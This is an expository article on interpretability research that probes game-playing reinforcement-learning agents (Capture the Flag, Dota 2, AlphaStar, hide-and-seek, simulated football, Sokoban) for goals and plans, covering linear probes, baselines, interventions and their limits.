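# Probing Multi-Agent Game-Playing Systems for Goals and Plans

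## The games, the agents and what can be read from a network

Game-playing agents are neural networks that learn from repeated play which action to take in each situation. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI trained such agents to play five demanding games and used various methods to find out what the networks had learned. Their results are evidence about whether a trained network has goals and plans, or only registers the state of the game and reacts to it.

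A single neuron's activity may not show whether an agent has a goal. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that plays Capture the Flag, a game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. They found a neuron that was active when the agent's teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise. The neuron may track progress towards a goal of capturing the flag, or it may only detect that the teammate has it. Its activity fits both accounts, because a detector would be as useful to an agent pursuing a capture as to one with a fixed habit of going to certain places whenever the detector is on. The game also displays the flags' status on the screen, so the neuron might do little more than relay that information.

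### How the agents learn and act

All five systems used reinforcement learning. An agent here is one trained network that controls one player. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the game then advances to its next state and returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that actions that lead to more reward become more probable.

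Training produces a policy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. This definition does not mention aims or foresight, so a device that chose its moves by tossing a coin would also have a policy.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the algorithms work with the return, a sum of all later rewards:

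R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value function, V(s) = E[R_t | s_t = s], is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. During training, when an action turns out better than the value function predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely.

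A value function predicts reward but does not specify how to obtain it. In the Capture the Flag agent and in OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, the policy and the value function share the same memory. That memory may therefore contain information about the future because training required a forecast, whether or not the choice of action depends on it. The hide-and-seek agents have a separate value network, which receives information about the whole scene, including what is hidden from the agent, and is used only during training.

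An agent's memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, a recurrent network computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the new observation. The agents need this memory because none of the five games gives a player complete information at every moment, and an agent that reacted only to its latest observation would lose track of anything that had gone out of view. All five systems use a type of recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory). Since the network's weights stay fixed during a match, nearly everything an agent carries from one moment to the next has to be in its hidden state.

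Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, hypothesize that the LSTM's memory should contain information about future plans, because it is one of the only mechanisms that could keep an agent's actions consistent over long stretches of a game. Their description of the network is sound, but the inference assumes that consistency needs a plan, and a good deal of consistency can come from the game itself. For example, a player halfway along a road can observe its position, and a policy that always continues from there will reach the end without having stored a destination.

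Opponents came from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, or from larger pools of agents. Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock is replaced by one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. Mixing in older opponents helps prevent this. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones.

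### What a probe measures

A hidden state may hold thousands of numbers, and none of them has a label. To find out what information they carry, researchers save hidden states from many matches, along with the true facts of the game at those moments, and fit a small classifier that predicts one chosen fact from the numbers. This classifier is a probe. In its common linear form it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

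where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its numbers, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe changes w and b and leaves the agent as it was.

Jaderberg and colleagues fitted probes of this kind for yes/no questions such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher p to a random moment when the answer is yes than to a random moment when it is no. Guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. When a probe does well, they say that the agent has "knowledge" of the fact, meaning that an outside classifier can extract the information. This leaves open whether the agent uses the information to choose its actions.

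### The five games

Capture the Flag runs on a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. A player scores by touching the flag in the opposing base and carrying it home while their own team's flag is there. A player tagged by an opponent returns to base, dropping the flag if they were carrying it. DeepMind trained its "For The Win" (FTW) agents in five-minute, two-against-two games on varying maps. Each agent receives a first-person image of 84 by 84 pixels fifteen times a second and cannot send messages to its teammate. Thirty agents with separate weights trained in parallel, and each game used four different agents, so no agent could rely on having the same teammate each time. The FTW agent has two LSTMs, one that updates at every step and one that updates every 5 to 20 steps, and an external memory that it can read from and write to.

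OpenAI's hide-and-seek game takes place in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders against one to three seekers in matches of 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move during the first 40% of each match. Agents can walk, grab objects and lock them in place. Each agent receives a list of objects and other agents, with their positions and velocities, rather than pixels. The system masks anything behind an obstacle or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. All agents share the same weights, but each has its own observations and its own 256-unit LSTM memory.

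Dota 2 is a commercial game in which two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps for OpenAI Five. Five copies of one network play the five characters, with the same weights but separate hidden states in a 4,096-unit LSTM. At every step, each copy receives about 16,000 values that describe the game. Teammates share their field of vision, so these inputs are nearly identical across the team, and an additional input marks which character the copy controls. Coordinated play is therefore ambiguous evidence of agreement between the copies, because the same function given almost the same input may produce matching actions without it. Berner and colleagues used hand-written scripts to set the order in which characters buy items, so any forethought this order seems to show did not come from the network.

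AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game about building an economy and an army. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes one-on-one matches in which a single network commands every unit on its side, so there are no teammates whose networks could be compared. "Multi-agent" refers to the league of almost 900 saved players that served as opponents during training, some of which existed only to expose weaknesses in the main agents. AlphaStar receives a list of visible units and an overview of the map, and must move a camera to get full information about an area. It uses an LSTM for memory. Before reinforcement learning, it learned to imitate the moves in 971,000 recorded human games, and during training it could receive a summary of a human strategy as an extra input.

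In DeepMind's simulated football, described by Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, two teams of two humanoid figures play 45-second matches. Each figure has 56 controllable joint movements, and its agent acts every 30 milliseconds. The agent receives measurements of its own body and the positions and velocities of the ball, the goalposts and the other players, all relative to itself. Each team consists of two copies of one policy that act independently. Each copy has its own LSTM memory and no access to the other's observations or actions. The football policy controls the joints indirectly, by sending 60 numbers to a lower-level controller that had learned from recordings of human movement. The researchers call these numbers a motor intention, which refers to the next short stretch of bodily motion rather than an intention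 to score.

### No search during play

Chess and Go programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero plan by simulating possible moves and the replies to them, then choosing the move with the best prospects. The branching record of these simulations, called a search tree, contains the program's plan in a form that anyone can inspect.

None of the five systems builds such a tree while it plays. Vinyals and colleagues call AlphaStar model-free, meaning that it has no separate component for simulating what the game will do next. Raiman and colleagues use the same term for OpenAI Five and add that it chooses only among elementary actions, with no built-in hierarchy of larger manoeuvres. At each step the network turns its observation and hidden state into action probabilities. Any planning would have to happen within that calculation or across successive hidden states.

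Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020), in *AI and Wargaming*, a review for the UK Ministry of Defence, note that AlphaStar used no search-based planning and say that its LSTM learned some form of planning by itself. Good play over thousands of steps is weak evidence for this. Over an enormous number of training matches, actions with bad long-run effects became less likely. The trained policy may therefore respond well to a situation because similar responses worked in training, without calculating their consequences during the match.

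The FTW agent comes closest to having built-in lookahead. Its slower LSTM predicts how an internal variable will develop until the next slow update, and training penalises the faster LSTM for deviating from that prediction. Jaderberg and colleagues chose this design to encourage planning and the use of memory. At fifteen steps a second, the prediction covers between a third of a second and 1.3 seconds, which is long enough to steady a movement through a doorway but much too short for a trip to the enemy base and back.

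### Training objectives and represented goals

The word "goal" has two meanings in this literature. A training objective is the quantity that the learning algorithm tries to increase by changing the weights. A goal representation is a variable inside the trained network that stands for an outcome and steers the agent's actions towards it. A network can do well on its objective without any such variable. In Capture the Flag, a policy that always turns towards home while carrying a flag will collect rewards for captures, though nothing in it stands for a capture. A network might also come to represent the entrance to the opposing base as a place to get to, even though reaching it earns no reward, because going through it usually comes before a reward.

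The FTW agent makes the two meanings easy to confuse. Its designers wanted it to win, but one result per five-minute match is too little to learn from, so they gave each agent a table of thirteen numbers, one for each type of event, such as "I captured the flag" or "Teammate picked up the flag". Reinforcement learning increased the discounted sum of these internal rewards. An outer, evolutionary process adjusted the tables by replacing weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, which favoured tables that helped agents win. In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's account for general readers, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) wrote that learned rewards let agents "generate their own internal goals". In the terms used here, the table is part of the training objective. It determines which behaviour training strengthens, but it does not show that the network contains a variable for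 the events in the table.

The other systems also trained on something other than the result alone. OpenAI Five's designers wanted it to beat professional players, but they based its reward on a hand-picked mix of events, including deaths and resource collection. The football agents were meant to win matches but learned from substitute rewards, and training also pushed them towards skills from earlier drills. AlphaStar received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus rewards for following human strategies and a penalty for departing from its imitation of human play. This imitation makes it harder to search for plans in AlphaStar, because the people in the recorded games were planning, and a network that copies them well will put up buildings in a sensible order whether or not it plans.

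Hide-and-seek has the simplest objective. At each step, hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and seekers receive the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for leaving the play area. Agents get no reward for using boxes or ramps, and no reward at all during the 96 steps of preparation, so any useful work hiders do in that time can increase their reward only afterwards.

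Objectives also differ in how heavily they discount future rewards. The FTW agent trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so at fifteen steps a second, a reward one minute away keeps about one ten-thousandth of its value. Raiman and colleagues give OpenAI Five's discount factor as roughly 0.99984, which leaves a reward one minute away with 93% of its value. AlphaStar's reward for winning had no discount. Giving more weight to distant rewards can lead training to favour actions with distant benefits, but it does not determine how the network produces those actions. When OpenAI Five's memory was trained, errors were propagated back through only 16 steps, about two seconds of play. If its hidden state holds anything for minutes at a time, it did not learn to do so from errors propagated back over those minutes.

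The objective explains why a network would keep track of the teammate, as the neuron in the opening example does. A teammate picking up the flag is one of the thirteen events in the reward table, and the FTW agent receives the previous step's reward as an input, so information about the event can reach the network through the reward as well as the image. The neuron could have formed for that reason alone. To count as a goal representation, it would have to be active before the teammate has the flag and push the agent towards actions that help the teammate get it.

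## How a plan could be told apart from a state feature

The neuron that follows the teammate's flag tracks a state feature, a fact about the game's present or past. A plan representation would be an internal variable that represents the agent's own later actions or subgoals and helps cause them. The two are easy to confuse because a skilled player's next moves depend heavily on its current situation, so a variable that tracks the situation will often predict those moves.

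In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. This definition helps to separate a plan from a state feature because a prediction counts only if the network uses it to choose its behaviour. A network that forecast the winner of every match would not qualify if it would have played the same way without the forecast. The paper calls the extent to which model-free networks plan in this sense an important open question.

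### Six claims and their tests

Researchers' claims about what a network's activity contains vary widely in strength, and each needs its own test. The table starts with the weakest.

| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state carries a fact about the present | A probe recovers the fact from the hidden state | The current observation may already show the fact |
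| It carries a fact about the past | A probe recovers something that has gone out of view, and the same probe trained on the current observation fails | Memory can exist without any aim |
| It carries a forecast, meaning information about what will probably happen | A probe predicts a later event better than the observation does | The event may be the opponents' doing, or simply what usually follows from such a position |
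| It carries the agent's own later choice | A probe predicts the choice better than a classifier that has both the observation and the next action | The information may be a remembered cue that a fixed rule will act on later |
| The variable steers behaviour | An intervention, which changes the variable while the agent plays, makes the agent do what the new value stands for | A remembered cue steers behaviour too |
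| The variable belongs to a process that weighs consequences | When something blocks the route, the variable changes to a workable route before the agent gets there | Training may have taught a separate response to each kind of obstacle |

The network computes the next action from the hidden state, so the hidden state must contain that action in some form. A probe for whether the agent will soon go left can therefore score well just by detecting a left turn that is about to start.

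A variable can pass a test further down the table without passing those above it. For example, an intervention can work perfectly on a variable that only records who holds the flag, because making that record false may well send the agent somewhere else. Decoding and intervention test different things, so a case for planning needs both.

### A maze with one fork

A T-shaped maze shows how the tests work. An agent walks along a corridor for ten steps and then turns left or right at a fork. A flag lies at the end of the left arm in half of the matches and the right arm in the rest, and the agent always reaches it. A researcher saves the agent's hidden state at step 5 and trains a probe to predict which way it will turn. The results could be very different for three agents that all reach the flag every time.

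The first agent starts a little to the left or right of the corridor's midline, and in this version of the maze the flag is always on the same side as the start. The agent stays on that side of the corridor and turns that way. The probe on its hidden state predicts the turn perfectly. But the agent can see which wall is closer, so the observation baseline, which is the same classifier trained on the agent's raw input, also predicts the turn perfectly, and using the hidden state does not improve the prediction.

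The second agent doesn't know where the flag is until it reaches the fork and sees it. At every earlier step, the probe is right 50% of the time, which is chance. This agent fetches the flag in every match without choosing a branch while it is in the corridor.

For the third agent, a light flashes on the flag's side at step 0 and then goes out, after which the corridor looks the same in every match and the agent's next action is always "forward". The hidden state still predicts the turn perfectly, while the observation and the next action predict it no better than chance. If both arms held a flag, an agent that picked a side at random at step 0 and kept to it would produce the same results.

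| Agent | Probe on hidden state, step 5 | Observation baseline, step 5 | Next action, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns to the side nearer its start | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| First sees the flag at the fork | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stored a light or a random choice at step 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The conditional mutual information I(c; h | o, a) quantifies this comparison, where c is the later choice, h is the hidden state, o is the observation and a is the next action. It is the number of bits of information that h adds about c when o and a are already known. It equals 0 for the first two agents and 1 for the third.

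Even that one bit does not establish that the agent has a plan. The third agent may have learned a rule such as "at the fork, turn to the side where the light was". Its hidden state then stores a fact about the past, and the rule turns that fact into an action ten steps later. Another agent might have worked out at step 0 that the flag was on the left and decided then to turn left. In ordinary matches, "the light was on the left" and "I will turn left" are either both true or both false, so no probe can show which one the variable represents. Intervening on the variable can't distinguish them either, because flipping it reverses the turn in both cases.

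To tell a plan from a state feature, the researcher has to break the link between the light and the correct turn. Suppose the light flashes on the left, but at step 6 a barrier across the left arm comes into view, along with a detour to the flag through the right arm. An agent with the simple rule keeps its variable at "left" and walks into the barrier. In an agent that plans, the variable should change to "right" around step 6, before the turn, even though the light flashed on the left. The barrier also has to be new to the agent. If training included thousands of barriers, the agent may have learned another rule, "light on the left and barrier on the left means turn right", which it could follow without planning.

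The same test can distinguish a goal from a route. When the barrier appears, a variable that represents the flag's location should stay at "left", while a variable that represents the next turn should change.

When the choice is random, the agent has no cue to remember, so the stored value can only concern the turn. If that value causes the turn, it is a plan representation in the minimal sense, even though the agent chose without comparing outcomes. An agent can therefore hold a plan without having planned, and evidence of a stored choice is weaker than evidence of the process that Ngo and colleagues define.

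### Controls for probes

An untrained network is a useful comparison because an LSTM with random weights also mixes each observation into its hidden state, where traces can last for several steps. A probe on such a network might recover the light at step 5 with fair accuracy. If a probe on the trained agent is no more accurate, the agent has not learned to remember the light.

The observation baseline controls for what the agent can currently see, but the significance of beating it depends on the game. In the maze, the light has gone out, so no classifier could recover it from the view of the corridor. In a game where everything is visible, a powerful enough classifier could predict much of the future from the observation alone, including the moves of a predictable agent. A simple baseline may fail there because it cannot do the calculation. If a probe of the hidden state beats that baseline,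 the network has processed the information in the observation, but its hidden state may not contain any additional information.

Unequal class sizes can make a useless probe look good. If an agent turns left in 95% of matches, a classifier that always predicts "left" is correct 95% of the time. AUC avoids this problem because a classifier that always gives the same answer scores only 50%. But AUC can still overstate how useful a probe is for rare events. If an event happens at 1% of moments, a yes/no classifier that detects 90% of these but also raises a false alarm at 10% of the other moments has an AUC of 90%, even though eleven out of twelve of its alarms are false.

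The probe must also be too simple to solve the task itself. Suppose a hidden state contained a map of the maze but no route. A large neural network trained as a probe could learn to find the route from the map, and the researcher would credit the agent with a calculation that the probe had done. A linear probe can do little of this calculation, but it also misses information stored in a more complicated form, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

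### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most complete evidence of a plan comes from Sokoban, a single-player game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into the wrong corner, can make a level impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

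Like AlphaStar, the agent is model-free and has no built-in search. Its network is a stack of three LSTMs whose memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square. It runs its recurrent calculation three times per move, and the researchers call each run an internal tick. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. It also solved more of the harder levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps before its first move, which suggests that it does something useful with the extra time.

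Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for plans in the form of two concepts, each of which labels every square on the board as up, down, left, right or never. The first concept is whether the agent will step onto the square again in the rest of the level and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction. The correct label depends only on the agent's later play, so a successful probe has to find information about the agent's future behaviour.

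Most squares have the label "never", so plain accuracy would mislead. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's answers that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. They averaged the score over the five labels so that each counts equally. One set of linear probes received only the 32 memory numbers for the square in question and another received a 3-by-3 patch. The baselines received the same squares of the raw observation. Averaging the published scores for each label gives these results, with ranges across the network's three layers:

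| Input to the probe | Agent's movements | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Memory, 3-by-3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Observation, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is a weak comparison because its only input is whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent, and it predicts "never" almost everywhere. The 3-by-3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large. A powerful classifier could in principle predict the agent's route from the whole board, since the player can see everything in Sokoban and this agent always takes its highest-rated action after training. The gap shows that the network has combined information from distant parts of the board and stored the result, square by square, in a form that a linear probe with 160 parameters can read.

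The results depended heavily on which concept was probed. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action at each of one to ten steps ahead. These probes received a layer's entire memory and had 64 times as many parameters, yet they only slightly outperformed the observation baseline. The agent seems to store its route as a map of places and directions rather than as a sequence of timed moves. A researcher who had probed only for future actions at each time step would have found little sign of a plan, and the same could happen in any game where it is hard to guess how an agent represents its plans.

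#### Revising the plan

To see whether plans develop, the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it fifteen extra ticks. They decoded both concepts after each tick and compared them with what the agent later did. The decoded plans became more accurate over this time. The board did not change, so the improvement had to come from the network's own calculation, and a remembered cue would not be expected to improve in this way.

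Another experiment used levels in which the agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so seals off a corridor containing another box and target. With corridors of length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. To solve at least half, it needed to stand still for two steps at length 10 and three at length 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end during the wait. When the route reached the entrance, the agent's planned first push changed to one that left the corridor open. A search that spreads a few squares at a time would produce this pattern, whereas a stock response to blocked corridors would have no obvious need for more waiting time in longer ones.

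Bush and colleagues describe the network's planning as a search that runs forward from boxes and backward from targets, extending several routes at once. They show examples in which the network first routes two boxes to the same target and then redirects one. They also changed levels during play, which did not happen in training. In all five examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the decoded plan shifted to another route. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the plan changed in three of five examples and stayed on the longer route in the other two. These levels were hand-built and chosen for illustration, and the researchers give no success rate over a larger set, so the evidence that the network revises its plans is less firm than the probe scores.

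#### Changing the plan

The interventions reused what the probes had learned. A linear probe has a list of weights for each label, and this list can serve as a direction in the network's memory. If g is the memory for one square and w_k is the probe's list for label k, the intervention replaces g with

g′ = g + w_k

which pushes the memory towards label k for that square. The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short option. They added the "never" direction to the squares of the short option at every step, and a direction of travel at the start of the long one until the agent had taken it. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar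 size.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked better than one might expect. Their success rates for the agent's path had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five attempts, so some of them must have diverted the agent often. The probe directions were far more consistent, with standard deviations of at most 2.4 points. The evidence for the probe directions is strongest at layer 3 and weakest for box routes at layer 1.

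Two results from Bush and colleagues count against the objection that the intervention merely nudges the next move at the junction, after which the agent continues along whichever path it is on. First, in the examples they show, the plan decoded four steps later follows the long route across the board, so the change had spread beyond the squares they altered. Second, the agent failed all 200 levels of another set with the corridor trap when it had no time to wait, but it solved most of them when they altered layer 2 to mark the corridor's entrance as a square the agent would step onto. Disturbing a network is much less likely to produce a solution it had missed than to make its play worse.

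The study provides good evidence of plan representations that the agent uses and improves, but less evidence about goals. Bush and colleagues infer from the decoded routes that the goal of the search is to connect boxes with targets, and the network produced such routes even when they removed the agent from the board. However, they did not isolate a variable that represents this goal.

#### How far the method travels

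The work was easier in Sokoban because the game is deterministic, fully visible and has no other players, and because the agent's memory has a place for every square. The LSTMs in Capture the Flag and Dota 2 hold plain lists of numbers with no such layout, and in those games the outcome of a route depends on opponents. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in other Sokoban networks. One, with nine layers and a single tick per move, was closer to an ordinary recurrent agent. Its memory represented the two concepts robustly only in some of the later layers, and the interventions needed directions four times as strong. Another network, which had no memory, appeared to build its plan from layer to layer within a single move. They also report preliminary results from a version of Pac-Man, and they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Other researchers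 have begun to try the method on pairs of agents.

### The Sokoban findings as a checklist

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) turned the Sokoban results into a list of eleven findings to test AI systems as researchers. Chung had also worked on the original study. In a research environment called Station, six language-model agents were asked whether a trained Sokoban agent forms internal plans. They could run experiments on the agent but had no access to the earlier paper or the web. A language model then checked their final reports against the list. Its judgments matched those of a researcher from the original study in 64 of 66 sample cases.

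Four items on the list concern probing: the memory predicts consequences of the agent's moves better than a baseline, these predictions reach several steps ahead, and a spatially local probe can recover them from the LSTM layers. Four concern how plans form, including how the agent refines them over ticks and revises routes that do not work. The other three concern interventions, including a test on levels with both a short and a long solution.

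Station recovered 75.8% of the findings on average over three runs. The rate was 99.1% for probing, 63.9% for plan formation and 60.5% for interventions. Other AI research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% overall and none of the intervention findings. Du and Chung attribute this partly to those systems choosing unsuitable probing targets early on, which spoiled the later steps. Station's agents usually found suitable concepts but had more trouble using them to change behaviour, and they did not discover the search from both ends. The original paper appeared in April 2025, and some of the models were trained on later data that may have included its results. But the scoring required experimental evidence for each finding, so the runs also serve as a partial replication of the Sokoban results.

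Only part of the list applies to other games. Searching from both ends and extending routes in parallel are features of one planning method, and an agent could plan without either. A local probe makes sense only when the agent's memory has a spatial layout. The criteria that still apply are that the suspected plan predicts the agent's later behaviour better than a baseline does, that it is refined without new information, that bad routes are revised, and that interventions have predictable effects.

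### What capability alone can prove

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to meet a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. This result offers a way to learn about a network without examining its internals.

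Their agent receives a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. If P̂ is the estimate of P that someone can extract from the agent's choices, then

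|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n = 11 and about 0.07 when n = 101. Agents that can handle longer sequences must therefore have more accurate models.

The proof works by querying the policy. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent must choose between opening the door on more than k of its next n pulls and opening it on k or fewer, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent chooses the likelier one. Repeating the choice with other values of k shows where the agent switches goals, and that point reveals the probability. Because the method uses only the agent's choices, no probe could have done the calculation in the agent's place.

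Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities. They also note that their main theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

Agents trained on one fixed game need not meet the theorem's premises. The FTW agent, OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents learned to do well on a fixed type of match, and nobody can give them an arbitrary sequence of states as a goal. A policy can be good at winning one game without containing accurate predictions about actions it would never take. AlphaStar can receive a summary of a human strategy, but such summaries cover a narrower range of goals than the theorem does. The proof also assumes that the agent sees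 the full state and that the environment's probabilities stay fixed. All five team and strategy games hide information, and from one player's point of view the probabilities change whenever the opponents change how they play.

An agent that falls outside the theorem can still have a world model. The Sokoban agent had a fixed objective and took no goal as an input, so the theorem does not apply to it either. Decoding its memory and changing the contents nevertheless provided evidence that it anticipates the results of its moves.

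## Linear probes of the game situation in Capture the Flag and football

Unlike the Sokoban agent, the Capture the Flag and football agents have memories with no spatial layout, so researchers probed them with yes/no questions about things like who holds the flag or who is closest to the ball. Nearly all the questions are about the present or moments very close to it, so they mainly test for state features.

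### Two hundred features in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes/no questions and asked each one about five points in time, from 20 frames before to 20 frames after the current moment, which gave 200 features. The correct answers came from the game engine, which tracks the whole match, including events the agent cannot see.

The researchers fitted a separate linear probe for each feature, using the hidden states of both the slow and the fast LSTM as its input. If p is the probe's output and y is the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), logistic regression chooses the probe's weights by minimising

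L = −Σ c(y) · [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The factor c(y) makes the regression "balanced". It is larger for the rarer answer, so the yes and no cases have equal total weight.

The data covered 4.5 million situations, as many as one player goes through in 1,000 matches. The researchers divided the matches into three groups, fitted each probe on two of them and tested it on the third, then rotated the groups. Dividing the data by match matters because consecutive situations are a fifteenth of a second apart and almost identical, so a probe trained on one and tested on the next could score well by recognising the match. The probes did not receive the agent's external memory, so the scores don't reflect anything stored only there.

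### Comparisons with other agents

Jaderberg and colleagues highlight their probe result for the state "both flags are stray", in which both flags lie on the ground away from their bases. In this state, a team must return its own flag to base before it can score. The probe had an AUC of 91% on the FTW agent, against 70% on an agent trained by plain self-play.

The researchers give this as an example of how well the FTW agent encodes the past, but the result may depend little on memory. The screen shows the status of the flags, and a separate analysis found that the agent's estimate of future reward was sensitive to parts of this display. A flag that was on the ground a second ago is usually still there, so a network that accurately encodes the display would do well on a question about the recent past.

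The 21-point gap is also hard to attribute to any one cause. The self-play agent had one LSTM instead of two, trained against copies of itself instead of a varied population, received the game's standard points as its reward, and was a weaker player.

Another comparison used an FTW agent with random weights to show how much information reaches the hidden state without learning. On the indoor maps, for example, the red team's base is red, the blue team's base is blue, corridors are yellow and other rooms are grey. Even a random network responds differently to red and yellow images, so a probe could probably tell from its hidden state what kind of room the agent is in.

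Training can also remove information. *What shapes feature representations?* compared how well a classifier could recover an image's shape and texture from untrained image-recognition networks and from networks trained to recognise one of the two. It reports that training made the feature the task required easier to recover, and the other harder to recover, than in the untrained network. A probe score for a trained agent is therefore hard to interpret alone, since even a respectable score could be lower than the agent's score before training.

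The 2018 paper has no baseline trained directly on the agent's observations. Logistic regression on the pixels would be a poor choice. A flag can appear anywhere in the image and at any size, so no fixed list of weights on the 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 pixel values could detect it reliably. A better baseline would be an image-recognition network trained to answer the same 40 questions from only the latest image. If the probe on the hidden state did better than this network, the agent's memory would be the likely reason.

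### The order in which features appeared

Jaderberg and colleagues repeated the probes on versions of the agent saved at different points in its 450,000 training games. The probes could first decode features related to the agent's own base, then the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later tagging and the teammate's situation. The researchers describe this as the agent learning immediately useful facts about the flag before other facts.

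Early in training, the agent's internal rewards gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag both doubled. Features related to an event may therefore have become easier to decode as the event came to matter more for reward.

The order could also reflect what the agent had seen most often. Players start in their own base and return there whenever an opponent tags them, so even a beginner sees it constantly. An agent sees much less of the opponents' base until it has learned to cross the map. The 2018 results do not show which explanation is right. Both concern how state features form, and an agent could acquire the features in this order without representing a capture as a goal.

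### How far ahead the "future" questions reach

Some of the 200 features concern the future, such as "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" A correct answer could be taken as evidence of a plan, so it matters how far ahead the question is. The longest interval is 20 frames, but Jaderberg and colleagues do not define a frame. The agent acts 15 times a second and the game repeats each action four times, so the game runs at 60 frames a second. Twenty frames is therefore 1.3 seconds if a frame is one of the agent's steps, or a third of a second (five of the agent's steps) if it is a game frame.

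Both intervals, a third of a second and 1.3 seconds, are less than half a percent of a five-minute match. To be in the opponents' base 1.3 seconds from now, a player must already be in it or close to an entrance, so its position and direction of movement are usually enough to predict whether it will be there. A third of a second is only slightly longer than the 258 milliseconds FTW agents take on average to try to tag an opponent who has just appeared. The same researchers used two-second clips to sort the agents' behaviour into types such as defending the home base. Even at 1.3 seconds, the "future" questions look ahead by less than the length of one clip.

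Testing for a plan would require predicting events much further ahead, such as whether an agent in its own base will cross the map for the flag or stay to defend. None of the 200 features can test this, because they extend at most 20 frames ahead.

### What the agent trained to predict

Jaderberg and colleagues never explicitly trained the agent to model the 200 features, and they conclude that these concepts emerged spontaneously from reinforcement learning. But the agent also trained on two auxiliary tasks, which give a network more to learn from than reward alone. In reward prediction, the network receives three consecutive observations and predicts the reward that follows. Half of the examples lead to a reward or penalty. In pixel control, the network learns how its actions can change different parts of the image.

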